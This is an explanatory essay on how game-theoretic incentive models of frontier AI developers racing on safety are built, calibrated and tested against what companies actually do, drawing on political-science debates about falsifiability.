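# How incentive models of AI developers are tested against what the developers do

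## What an incentive model claims and how it can be tested

A handful of companies train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), xAI (Grok), and Meta, which owns Facebook. Writers call them frontier developers, or labs. They sell similar products to many of the same customers, need enormous amounts of money for computing hardware, and hire from the same small pool of researchers. Each also expects to benefit from reaching a new capability first.

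Many claims about AI developers assume that a company serves its own interest and competes for a large prize, and conclude that it will skimp on safety testing, release early, or drop a promise once the promise becomes expensive. An incentive model is an argument of this kind, in equations or in plain words, that derives a developer's conduct from assumed goals and a competitive position. The same two assumptions can also explain nearly anything a company has already done. For example, they can explain an early release as racing and a delayed one as protecting the company's reputation. Economists and political scientists argued for decades about how to tell a forecast that could have proved wrong from an explanation that could not, and most of what they worked out also applies to AI companies.

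### From incentives to a prediction

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) works through one such argument step by step. All three authors listed OpenAI as their affiliation, so this model of AI companies comes from people at an AI company.

One incentive model starts with the forces that push a company toward care. Buyers pay less for a product they think is unsafe, courts make companies pay for harm, and regulators fine them or ban the product. If everyone knew exactly how risky the product was, and the company bore the full cost of any damage, it would spend about the right amount on safety. For AI, each of these forces is weaker than usual. Buyers can't judge the safety of a complex machine-learning system, and even its makers have trouble. Much of the harm would fall on people who didn't buy the product. A large enough disaster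 would cost more than the company owns, so the company has little reason to worry about the part it couldn't pay. Regulators would need detailed technical knowledge to write good rules, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can move to another.

Now suppose that companies compete, and that coming first is worth more than coming second, and second more than third. A company that shifts money and time from safety work to development improves its expected place and worsens everyone else's, so the others have a reason to do the same. If they all do it, they finish in roughly the same order as they would have anyway, but with riskier products. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that no company gains by changing its choice alone, even though they would all prefer the outcome in which every company keeps up its safety work.

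Askell and colleagues put the choice into a short inequality. Let *p* be the probability, in one company's eyes, that its rival develops responsibly. Write *a* for the company's payoff if both are careful, *b* if it is careful alone, *c* if it alone cuts corners, and *d* if both do. Care pays when

*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*

With the invented numbers *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 4 and *d* = 1, the left side is 3*p* and the right side is 3*p* + 1, so cutting corners is better for the company however much it trusts its rival. If a new penalty lowers *c*, the reward for being the only one to cut corners, from 4 to 2, the right side becomes *p* + 1, and care is better whenever *p* is above one half. The penalty alone has made the company's conduct depend on how much it trusts its rival.

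Nobody can measure *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* for OpenAI, but an outsider can hope to check which way conduct changes when one condition changes. Economists call this relationship a comparative static. If this argument is right, safety effort should fall as rivals draw level, and rise when penalties rise or when companies come to trust one another. Other researchers have since built full mathematical models of such races, some with less obvious results.

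The paper claims less for its argument than people who invoke it often do. It assumes that companies care only about profit in order to model a kind of "worst case scenario", and it explicitly says that this assumption is not plausible. It grants that being first may bring little advantage, since latecomers can learn from the leader's mistakes. It says that it analyzes pessimistic scenarios and does not make a forecast.

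Askell and colleagues also raise a possible counterexample to their own argument: drug companies gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and buyers already make drug companies bear more of the cost of a failure. That may well be right, but this kind of explanation could be used to defend any theory against any counterexample. This one can be tested, because it implies that safety effort should drop if liability is weakened in an industry where companies profit from moving fast. Askell and colleagues concede in a footnote that some unidentified factor may be restraining drug companies, and that it may restrain AI companies too.

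### Why a failed prediction rarely sinks a model

Suppose an analyst predicts that a developer with a rival three months behind will shorten its safety testing, and the developer lengthens it. A defender of the model could reply that the developer believed its rival was a year behind, that it expected a new law, or that its largest customers were banks that wanted to see test results. Each reply is an auxiliary assumption, an added claim about beliefs or circumstances that the model needs in order to predict anything definite. The political scientists Clarke and Primo (2007) made this criticism of their own discipline in *Modernizing Political Science*. Modellers know from the start that some of their assumptions are false, so they cannot tell from a failed prediction which one is responsible. A successful prediction also proves little, because false assumptions can lead to true conclusions.

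How much an incentive model rules out depends on how broadly it defines self-interest. If self-interest means this year's profit, the model rules out many acts, such as turning away paying customers without getting something back. If it also includes reputation, the developer may turn them away. Once it includes fear of regulation and of a catastrophe that would ruin the company's owners along with everyone else, it is hard to name an act that the model excludes.

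A model of self-interested voters predicts that people will stay at home, because one vote almost never decides an election, yet millions of people vote. Some theorists answered that voters are maximising their sense of civic virtue. *A Model That Pretends to Explain Everything*, a newspaper article by the Yale political scientist Ian Shapiro, argues that repairs of this sort save the model by making it banal. This is a fair criticism, but the repair would be legitimate if someone said in advance which citizens have more civic virtue and then checked whether they vote more. Models of AI companies need the same test. Reputation and fear are real motives, but the modeller has to fix their weight before looking at what the company did.

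Askell and colleagues note that a company may underinvest in safety because it is overconfident about its system or fails to foresee the consequences. Such a company would test too little even if it had no rivals, so inadequate testing alone does not show that a race caused it.

### One delay, three motives

A developer might finish a model in March and announce that it will hold the model back for six months on safety grounds. At least three motives could explain this. The company may be after profit, because its servers cannot yet handle the demand or because caution helps its reputation with large customers. It may fear lawsuits and fines. Or its managers may believe that release would do serious harm and be willing to lose money to prevent it. All three explanations predict both the delay and the announcement, so those two facts are not enough to tell them apart. Their predictions begin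 to differ when the developer's circumstances change.

| What happens next | Profit motive | Liability motive | Sincere safety motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival releases an equally capable model | Release soon, because waiting now loses customers | Release if the rival attracts no lawsuits | Could go either way: a second such model may add little harm |
| Lawmakers shield developers from suits and fines | Little change, unless expected damages were a large cost | Release | The delay continues |
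| A safeguard works but makes the model dearer to run | Skip it unless customers want it | Adopt it if courts would expect it | Adopt it |
| Internal tests go badly and no outsider knows | Release if customers are unlikely to notice | Delay if a court could later obtain the results | Delay, and probably warn other developers |

Real companies have all these motives at once, though the mix may differ between the chief executive and the sales department. At best, the table can help an observer find out which motive is decisive at a particular moment. The bottom row separates the motives rather well, but outsiders seldom see the situation it describes.

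Conduct that every explanation predicts barely changes the odds between them, however virtuous or cynical it looks. Suppose a safety-minded company would announce such a delay with probability 0.8 and a profit-minded one with probability 0.6. Seeing the delay then multiplies the odds in favour of the safety motive by only about 1.3. If the delay continues after lawmakers have removed the legal risk and a rival has begun taking customers, the two probabilities might be 0.6 and 0.1, which gives a factor of 6. These figures are invented, but most evidence about motives works this way.

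Anthropic held back its first Claude model until another company had released a comparable product. In a 2023 report, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) interpreted the delay as a costly signal that Anthropic did not want to set off hasty releases, because it gave up time that it could not recover. The months of waiting are better evidence of this than the eventual release, because Anthropic gave up the chance to be first by waiting, whereas a profit-seeking company would also have released its model once a rival had.

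An action that gives up revenue, time or position deserves more weight than a statement because it is harder to fake. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for how easily a developer can send a signal without doing what the signal stands for. Forgoing six months of sales, for example, is harder to fake than publishing a set of principles.

Cost alone doesn't show the motive, though, since companies also spend heavily on advertising. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public because of its hacking abilities and gave access to chosen technology partners. Someone who takes Anthropic at its word sees this as restraint. Analysts at Fudan University see Anthropic's policy record as a long effort to build a safety narrative that strengthens its market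 position. Both readings fit what the company did, so choosing between them requires another fact that fits only one of them.

### The quarrel over method

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), the economist Milton Friedman argues that a theory should be judged by whether it predicts conduct better than its competitors do. He points out that no theory is fully realistic, since a complete theory of the wheat market would have to include even the colour of the traders' eyes. Critics often object that profit-only models of AI companies are unrealistic because the people who run these companies have convictions, and some of them plainly worry about what they are building. By Friedman's standard, those convictions are no objection to the model if the lab behaves as if only profit mattered.

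He had equally little patience with asking businessmen why they act as they do, which he compared to asking octogenarians for the secret of their long life. He wanted to know "what they do rather than what they say they do". His objection gives researchers who study AI developers a reason to be cautious about mission statements and interviews.

Friedman's best example shows how the approach can go wrong. He says one may treat cigarette firms as perfect competitors when working out how a tax would affect cigarette prices. The same assumption misleads under wartime price controls. Costs rose while the legal price held, so perfect competitors would have cut production. Production rose instead, because each firm wanted to keep its market share and the value of its brand. Friedman adds that people would doubtless have recognised this before the event. Perhaps they would have, but he is writing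 afterwards. An analyst who chooses between a competitive and an uncompetitive model after seeing the result can always pick the one that fits, so the fit doesn't test the model.

Forty years later, Green and Shapiro (1994) made much the same charge against their fellow political scientists. Their Spanish-language article *La política explicada por la teoría de la elección racional*, which presents the case of their book *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory*, examines theories that explain politics by the rational pursuit of individual goals. They found that theorists typically start from a known fact and look for assumptions about goals, beliefs and information that would make it rational. Such assumptions can always be found. Some of these models predict that collective action will fail and others predict that it will succeed, so one of them is right whatever happens. Green and Shapiro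 insisted that the data that inspired a theory cannot also confirm it. They accepted revising a theory after a failure, but objected that theorists rarely tested the revised version on anything new.

Johnson (1996), in *How Not to Criticize Rational Choice Theory*, replied that this is how modelling works. The assumption of rationality yields almost no predictions until the modeller specifies goals, attitudes to risk and the rules of the situation. If the result does not fit, the modeller concludes that he has misdescribed the situation and tries again, keeping the assumption of rationality. Johnson argued that theories compete with other theories, and that critics who offer no alternative mechanism have nothing to replace the one they attack. This seems a fair defence of a research programme, but it is little help to someone who wants to know whether a particular lab will keep a particular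 promise.

Another reply is that many models were never meant to forecast. Clarke and Primo compare models to maps in *The Modeling Enterprise in International Relations* (2013), which draws on their 2012 book *A Model Discipline*. The old Boston subway map puts one neighbourhood on the wrong side of another. It is still very good for getting around by subway, though useless for walking. On this view, a model can be useful by organising known facts or by showing what would follow from certain assumptions. The best-known model of two-party elections predicts that both parties will settle on the position of the median voter. The parties do not do this, but people have still learned a great deal about elections from the model.

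Not everyone goes as far as Clarke and Primo. Lauderdale's (2012) review of their book, also titled *A Model Discipline*, found their larger points compelling but disagreed about what to demand of a theoretical model. *Models, Conceptual and Predictive* (2021) defends prediction more directly. It argues that models do yield predictions, with varying precision, and that testing them means asking which explanation best accounts for what happened. Clarke and Primo also accept tests that compare rival explanations, so the two sides disagree less than their tone suggests.

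The argument by Askell and colleagues can fairly be judged by whether it clarifies the problem. But if somebody cites it as a reason to expect that Anthropic or Meta will cut its testing next year, they are using it to make a prediction, and it needs to be tested.

### Four questions for any test

1. Did anyone state the prediction beforehand? It need not predate all the evidence. A model that someone built to fit what developers did up to 2025 can still face a fair test on what they did in 2026.

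2. Could the prediction have failed? "Developers will balance safety against speed" survives any outcome. "This developer will release within thirty days of a rival's comparable model" does not, provided that someone has also said what counts as comparable.

3. Does a rival explanation predict something else? The rival has to be a serious one. Green and Shapiro observe that beating an opponent like Grenada says little about the military power of the United States, and "developers act at random" is a Grenada. Overconfidence, engineering delays and sincere belief are stronger opponents.

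4. Did anyone observe the conduct itself? Green and Shapiro describe a model that explained why legislatures favour their longest-serving members and why sitting legislators win re-election by wide margins. Neither was generally true. The claim that competition has made labs cut their safety testing could go the same way. To check it, somebody has to know how long the testing took before and how long it takes now, and a company's announcement that it takes safety seriously does not supply either number.

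## What formal models of competing developers predict

Askell and colleagues argued, mostly in words, that each developer has more reason to cut its safety work as rivals catch up. Other researchers have turned similar arguments into mathematical models, which specify the players, the choices open to each, and what each gets from every combination of choices. The predictions calculated from these models sometimes differ from what the verbal argument suggests. In one model, a third competitor makes the race safer. In another, two companies that care only about profit slow down together without signing an agreement.

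Most of the numbers in these models are invented, although *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Gan, calibrates a race of this kind. Again, the testable part is whether a developer becomes more or less careful when it gains a rival, learns more about its rivals, comes to think the technology is more dangerous, or falls behind.

### One winner and one chance to choose

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that many later modelling papers cite, usually in its 2016 journal version. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a number μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the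 highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners.

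Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is less odd than it sounds, since a developer may know its resources well without knowing how hard AI is to build. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s·e* to it, so it gains ε·*s·e*/μ. Against this, it has made its own AI more dangerous, which matters only if it would have won anyway, so it loses ε/*n*. The two balance when

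*s* = μ/(*n·e*)

or at *s* = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. The benefit of a small cut in safety is the same however many teams there are, but a team suffers from its own carelessness only when it wins, and with more teams it wins less often. Lower enmity helps a great deal. At *e* = 0.5 two teams choose complete safety, and five choose 0.4.

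The authors were surprised by the effects of giving the teams more information. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', weak teams take large risks to make up for their weakness. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster becomes 67% for two teams and 83% for five. If every team knows every team's capability, the strongest always wins, but it chooses a safety level of only *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, and one whose rival has nearly caught up chooses almost none.

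Even in this model, adding rivals can reduce the danger. When teams know only their own capability, with μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the formula gives a 3% chance of disaster with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Capability matters so much in this case that only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

Predicting what real companies will do requires values for *e* and μ. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses a similar model to study a pledge by developers to share extraordinary profits, gives two reasons why a firm might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster. Coming first may bring only a modest advantage, or a disaster may threaten the wider economy on which the firm depends. Both reasons are plausible, but an analyst could adopt either as an auxiliary assumption after seeing a developer behave well.

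The teams in this model also choose once and at the same time, so none of them can see a rival slow down and then respond. This assumption affects the model's predictions more than almost any other.

### Near and distant prizes

*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which teams can respond to each other's earlier moves. Reaching AI supremacy takes *W* rounds of work. Each round brings a small benefit, and the team that finishes first gets a large prize, which teams share if they finish together. Careful teams give up some payoff in each round and move at speed 1. Reckless teams avoid that loss and move at a speed *s* greater than 1 (*s* here is speed, not safety level). A team that is reckless throughout has a probability *p* of losing everything in a disaster. A third kind of team starts out careful and then copies its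 opponent's previous move.

Han and colleagues borrow from evolutionary biology. They assume that teams tend to imitate strategies that earn more, with occasional errors and experiments, rather than calculate an equilibrium.

If the prize is close, it outweighs everything earned on the way. With the prize per round set to 1, two careful teams get one half each. A reckless team that meets a careful one gets *s*(1 − *p*) on average, and the careful team gets nothing. Two reckless teams get half of *s*(1 − *p*) each. A population of careful teams therefore earns more than a population of reckless ones when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But carefulness spreads by imitation only if it earns more than recklessness against an even mix of careful and reckless opponents, which requires *p* above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

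For reckless teams that move one and a half times as fast, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, all the teams do better by being careful, and careful behavior spreads. Below 0.33, teams earn more collectively by being reckless, and the authors warn that regulation would do harm there. They count only the teams' own payoffs, however, so regulation might still benefit bystanders. Between the thresholds, all the teams would do better if all were careful, but recklessness takes over. In a simulation with *p* = 0.75, reckless teams made up 81% of the population. Teams that copy their opponent do not help much, because they have already lost the lead by the time they respond. Adding more teams widens the range between the thresholds, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one reckless team, which then wins.

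If the prize is very far away, the income from each round matters more, and copying works well. In two simulations with a million rounds and the same disaster risk of 0.75, only 13% and 20% of teams were reckless. Effective monitoring also helps here, because a team caught being reckless earns nothing in that round. On this model, safety at real companies should get worse as they come to believe the prize is near. Han and colleagues add that merely advertising the arrival of human-level AI could have this effect. Testing this requires knowing how near developers thought the prize was at different times, and their public statements may not show this because they also serve to attract investors.

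### Whether more rivals make things worse

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a contest in which each player chooses *x*, the amount of freedom it gives its technology. More freedom makes the product stronger, but if any player's *x* exceeds an unknown limit, a catastrophe hits all of them. The probability of catastrophe therefore depends only on the least careful player. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and an exponent α sets how much a stronger product improves the chance of winning. A player whose *x* is 10% higher than its only rival's wins 57% of the time when α is 3 and 95% of the time when α is 30. Each player loses 1 in a catastrophe, and the winner of the prize gains π.

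A player that is more careful than some rival reduces its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it loosens its limits to match the rival's. All the players end up equally reckless, at the level set by the one that most wants the prize. With two players, α = 30, π = 0.1, and risk rising in proportion to *x*, the probability of catastrophe is 42%, even though the gain from winning is only a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. Lowering α to 3 reduces the probability to about 7%.

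The risk is lower with more players. As Polborn points out, a small loosening of one player's limits is then less likely to decide the winner, while a catastrophe is just as bad for that player. For five players in the same example, his formula gives a risk of 32%. However, the formula ensures only that no player would gain from a small change. At 32%, one of the five could loosen its limits by just under a tenth in one step and raise its chance of winning from 20% to almost 80%, which would be worth the added risk. Polborn's own definition of an equilibrium requires that no player would gain from a large change either, and applying that requirement raises the figure to about 38%, which is still lower than for two players.

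The result also depends on two conditions. First, no player can value winning more than it fears the catastrophe, so π can be at most 1. Second, the players must settle on the best equilibrium. Complete recklessness by everyone is also always an equilibrium, because a player gains nothing by holding back when all the others are reckless.

A year later, Polborn and two colleagues reached the opposite result in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn 2026). In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Speed raises a firm's chance of arriving first. If the same total resources are split among more firms, more goes into speed, and AGI is more dangerous once it arrives.

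The two results are compatible because caution has a different downside in each model. In the 2025 model, it reduces competitive strength but costs no money, and every player brings a product to market. In the 2026 model, researchers and chips assigned to safety can't also be used to increase speed, and the first developer to finish gets the reward. Anyone testing the claim that more rivals make the race riskier should therefore specify what kind of new rival they mean. A company founded by researchers who leave an existing lab with a share of the available chips comes close to splitting a fixed pool, unlike a newcomer with its own money and hardware.

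Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size. Firms in smaller markets expect to gain from achieving AGI, while firms in larger ones race even though achieving it has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains that they do so "because other firms are racing," according to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work. A firm that stays out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on danger reverses at the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because the firms can then be both fast and careful. Restricting computing power could therefore reduce danger in an industry with many firms but increase it in one with few.

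According to its summary, this model helps explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while they spend billions on development. It does, because common rules would relieve each firm of the pressure to keep up. But the executives' behaviour was well known before the model appeared, and sincere alarm or a wish to burden smaller competitors would explain it too. A better test would be whether rivals slow down when one firm credibly commits to more safety and less speed, as the model also predicts.

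### Profit-seeking firms that slow down

In the models described so far, a developer has few ways to reward a rival for restraint. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) at every moment. The faster a firm goes, the faster its capability grows. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a steady rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below this threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, at a rate called the hazard, and would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms don't care about anyone else's losses.

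A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, its rival's progress lowers it at rate β, and α is larger than β. Both firms discount future profits at rate *r*. Suppose they are level with each other and with the safety threshold. If both pace, moving at speed *g* so that they stay on the threshold, profits grow at *g*(α − β) and there is no danger. If both race, profits grow at the full α − β, but the hazard λ threatens to end them. For a constant hazard, each unit of current profit is worth

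1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) if both pace, and 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ) if both race.

Pacing is at least as good as racing when the hazard the firms avoid is at least as large as the growth they give up, or λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β). With *g* = 0.5, α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the cutoff is 0.1. If *r* is 0.3 and the hazard is 0.15, pacing is worth 5 and racing is worth 4. When the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the growing hazard does.

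A second cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, comes from a firm that is ahead of a rival who will race no matter what. By holding its own progress to the speed of safety research for a while, the leader gives up (1 − *g*)α in profit growth and avoids the hazard. In the example this cutoff is 0.25, and above it a leader gains by slowing down even though its rival never returns the favour. The two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions:

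- Below 0.1, only racing is an equilibrium. Two level firms cannot keep up permanent pacing.
- From 0.1 to 0.25, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 0.25, pacing is an equilibrium, and racing regardless of circumstances is not.

None of this is quite the prisoner's dilemma that people usually have in mind. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sums up the common argument for carrying on as "if we don't build it, then they will". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither raced. The first set of numbers used earlier for Askell and colleagues' inequality (3, 0, 4 and 1) is an example. But two firms that are level in the lowest region here earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they would not want a joint slowdown, though the rest of the world would. In the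 middle region both firms would prefer to pace, but the expectation that the other will race stops them.

In the pacing equilibrium, when one firm is ahead, the follower races at full speed until it catches up. The leader decides whether to wait, and a long wait lowers its payoff. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.15, the leader waits if its lead is at most about 0.9, where 1 is the progress a firm makes by racing for one unit of time. If its lead is larger, it races forever. The follower has a reason to hurry because closing the gap makes the leader more willing to wait.

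The choice between pacing and racing can be very close. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead faces a rival that never slows. Pacing until the rival catches up is worth 0.3396 per unit of current profit, and racing at once is worth 0.3448. This 1.5% difference is far smaller than any outsider's uncertainty about a real company's profits.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because the firms give up less by moving only as fast as that research. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.04 and 0.1, and a hazard of 0.15 moves from the middle region into the top one. Patience also helps when the hazard grows during the race, because patient firms give more weight to later dangers. Even in the top region, the leader keeps racing if safety research starts far behind, because waiting for it would mean giving up too much.

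### Hidden progress, slow news and low trust

Developers use models internally before they release them, so rivals see old capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, during which the model earns nothing, poses no danger and stays hidden. A firm that breaks away from joint pacing can then build up a lead before its rival notices. Pacing fails at any lag in the lowest region and can survive any lag in the top region. In the middle region, it survives only if the lag is short enough. With *r* = 0.3, a hazard of 0.15 and the other numbers as before, the longest lag that permits pacing is about 1.8 units of time. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in each company could help by making internal progress visible sooner.

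A companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two firms that cannot restart development once they stop. The danger comes from developing the technology, so it ends when both have stopped. Each firm continues while its profits grow faster than the hazard. Past that point, it prefers to stop if its rival will stop too. If each firm immediately sees what the other does, both stop, because a firm that stops knows that its rival will see this and, with no one left to race, will stop as well.

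Slow monitoring can make racing forever an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. This happens when a firm finds out only after a random delay that its rival has stopped, and the average delay is long enough. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the delay has to average more than 15 units of time, while continued racing would destroy the industry after one unit on average. Monitoring would have to be extremely poor to sustain the race by itself, and even then there is another equilibrium in which the firms stop.

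Distrust does more harm. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever happens. With the same numbers and an average delay of two units, the model divides trust into three zones:

- If a firm gives its rival less than about a 9% chance of being rational, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- Between roughly 9% and 17%, the firms may stop at once or never.
- Above 17%, stopping becomes more and more likely. At 50%, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%.

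The level of trust required is surprisingly low. This result depends on the invented numbers, which include a very high hazard, but it suggests that modest trust can be enough when the danger is great and everyone agrees that it is.

Faster monitoring can make racing more likely. At a trust level of about 8%, the firms can stop together if news of each other's actions takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive, or less than about 0.6. Between those delays, each firm prefers to keep going until it has seen the other stop, so both race forever. A modest improvement in transparency between suspicious rivals could therefore lead to more racing. An analyst who doesn't specify the level of trust beforehand can use the model to explain either more racing or less.

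### Whether danger restrains anyone

In most of the models, a developer slows down once it believes a disaster would destroy it too. In Polborn's example with proportional risk, doubling the danger of each step makes the players halve *x*, so an observer would see much more caution even though the overall probability of catastrophe stays the same.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which competition forces firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible, even though they expect to lose by it and all face an existential catastrophe. The logic resembles Dziuda's. If others will cause the catastrophe anyway, a firm gains no protection by staying out, so danger restrains a developer only if its restraint lowers the danger, either directly or by leading rivals to slow down. The paper proposes private liability to deter firms before they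 deploy unsafe systems.

Fudenberg and Koh find another exception. If existing systems remain dangerous after development stops, a higher level of danger prolongs the race, because a firm that will probably lose everything anyway has little left to protect. The increase in danger with each further step does restrain it. In their September model, existing systems also remain dangerous during a pause, but greater danger favours pacing because safety research eventually catches up and ends the danger. The prediction therefore depends on whether developers believe a pause would give safety research time to solve the problem. Two companies with the same estimate of the danger could react in opposite ways if they disagree about that.

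### Why two equilibria forbid so little

Askell and colleagues' inequality illustrates that the theory predicts what companies will do only when combined with an assumption about what they expect of each other. When the reward for being the only one of two companies to cut corners is lowered to 2, there are two equilibria. If each company expects the other to be careful, both are careful and earn 3. If each expects the other to cut corners, both do so and earn 1.

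The middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's September model is larger and more complicated, but it too is consistent with both a race and a pause. If developers race for three years, pause for one and then race again, a defender of the model can say that they moved from one equilibrium to the other and back. Firms that remember the past can also pace themselves under the threat that any breach will start a permanent race or, under some conditions, take turns developing. A small rise in the hazard may have no visible effect, because both equilibria usually still exist afterward.

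Modellers often add a rule for choosing between equilibria, and these rules lead to different predictions. Polborn looks at the best equilibrium, following the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who argued that players in such games will naturally settle on it. In Han and colleagues' simulations, imitation and error determine the outcome, and in the middle range they favour recklessness even though everyone would be better off with care.

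Firms' behavior can still contradict a model of this kind. The September model would be wrong if level firms paced forever when the effective hazard was below the lower cutoff, or always raced when it was above the upper one. But nobody knows *g*, α, β or the hazard for OpenAI and Anthropic, so a defender of the model can nearly always claim that the hazard lies between the cutoffs, where neither pattern would contradict it. To make a testable prediction, an analyst would have to commit to a rule in advance, for example that the companies will keep racing until outside inspectors can check their training runs, and will slow down within six months after that.

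The date of a model also matters. Fudenberg and Koh open the September paper with the call to pace AI development that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made earlier that month. The July paper opens with remarks from January, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if all his competitors paused too and answered "I think so." By Green and Shapiro's standard, these statements cannot also serve as evidence for the models they inspired, but what the companies do next can.

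### Where the predictions conflict

| Change in conditions | Models that predict more caution | Models that predict less caution | Do the signs conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More rivals | Polborn, beyond two players, in the best equilibrium and with a modest prize; Armstrong and colleagues, if teams know only their own capability and skill matters most | Armstrong and colleagues in most other cases; Han and colleagues, if the prize is near; Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if firms split a fixed pool | Yes |
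| Better information about rivals | Fudenberg and Koh (September), in the middle region; Han and colleagues, for monitoring when the prize is distant | Armstrong and colleagues, compared with teams that know nothing; Fudenberg and Koh (July), in some cases of low trust | Yes |
| Greater perceived danger | Han and colleagues; Polborn; Fudenberg and Koh (September); Fudenberg and Koh (July), if stopping ends the risk | Fudenberg and Koh (July), if the risk outlasts a stop; no restraint in the suicide region of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Yes, depending on whether restraint reduces the danger |
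| Being behind | None | Armstrong and colleagues, if teams know only their own capability; Fudenberg and Koh (September), where the follower races | No |
| A rival close behind the leader | Fudenberg and Koh (September), in the middle region, where the leader waits | Armstrong and colleagues, if all capabilities are public | Yes |

Data can distinguish between two models only where their predictions conflict. Both models in the fourth row predict that lagging developers race harder than leaders, so confirming this would support both without favoring either, and finding that lagging developers are more careful would count against both.

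The predictions in the last row conflict most directly. As a rival closes in, the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model gives up its precautions, while the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's becomes more willing to slow down, because the wait will be short. Testing these predictions against each other would require measuring how far ahead the leading developer is at several dates, and what it does as the gap shrinks. The measurements should cover its speed of development and its safety testing separately, since the first model is about precautions and the second about pace, and a company could postpone its next AI model while still rushing the tests on its current one.

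## Models fitted to developers' actual choices

Most of the models so far use invented numbers. To bring such a model closer to reality, modellers often calibrate it, which means choosing its unknown numbers so that its output matches selected facts or estimates. Economists do this routinely because they can seldom observe a company's patience or its fear of a rival.

A model can match the choices it was fitted to even if it is wrong. Suppose an analyst assumes that a developer delays a release by *k* months for every month of its lead over the next company. If a developer with a four-month lead delays by two months, the analyst sets *k* to 0.5 and the model fits perfectly. With a different *k*, it would have fitted a delay of one month or ten months just as well. The first real test is whether another developer with a six-month lead delays by three months, as the model predicts if *k* stays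 at 0.5.

Two papers from 2026 calibrate models of AI developers. One is about a race between labs, and the other is about a single lab's decision on when to release an AI model.

### A race with its speed assumed

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, covers a "takeoff period" that begins when an AI system can automate the engineering behind AI models and ends when a system surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. Each lab keeps the same share throughout, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models can react to each other. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. Otherwise, they compete for a prize, and arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning it.

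In Gan's main case, three racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule holds all three to the same research share, set at the level that is best for them together, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%.

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. Gan also assumed that labs moving at this speed spend half their computing power on capability research, then calculated how strong competition must be for each lab to choose that share.

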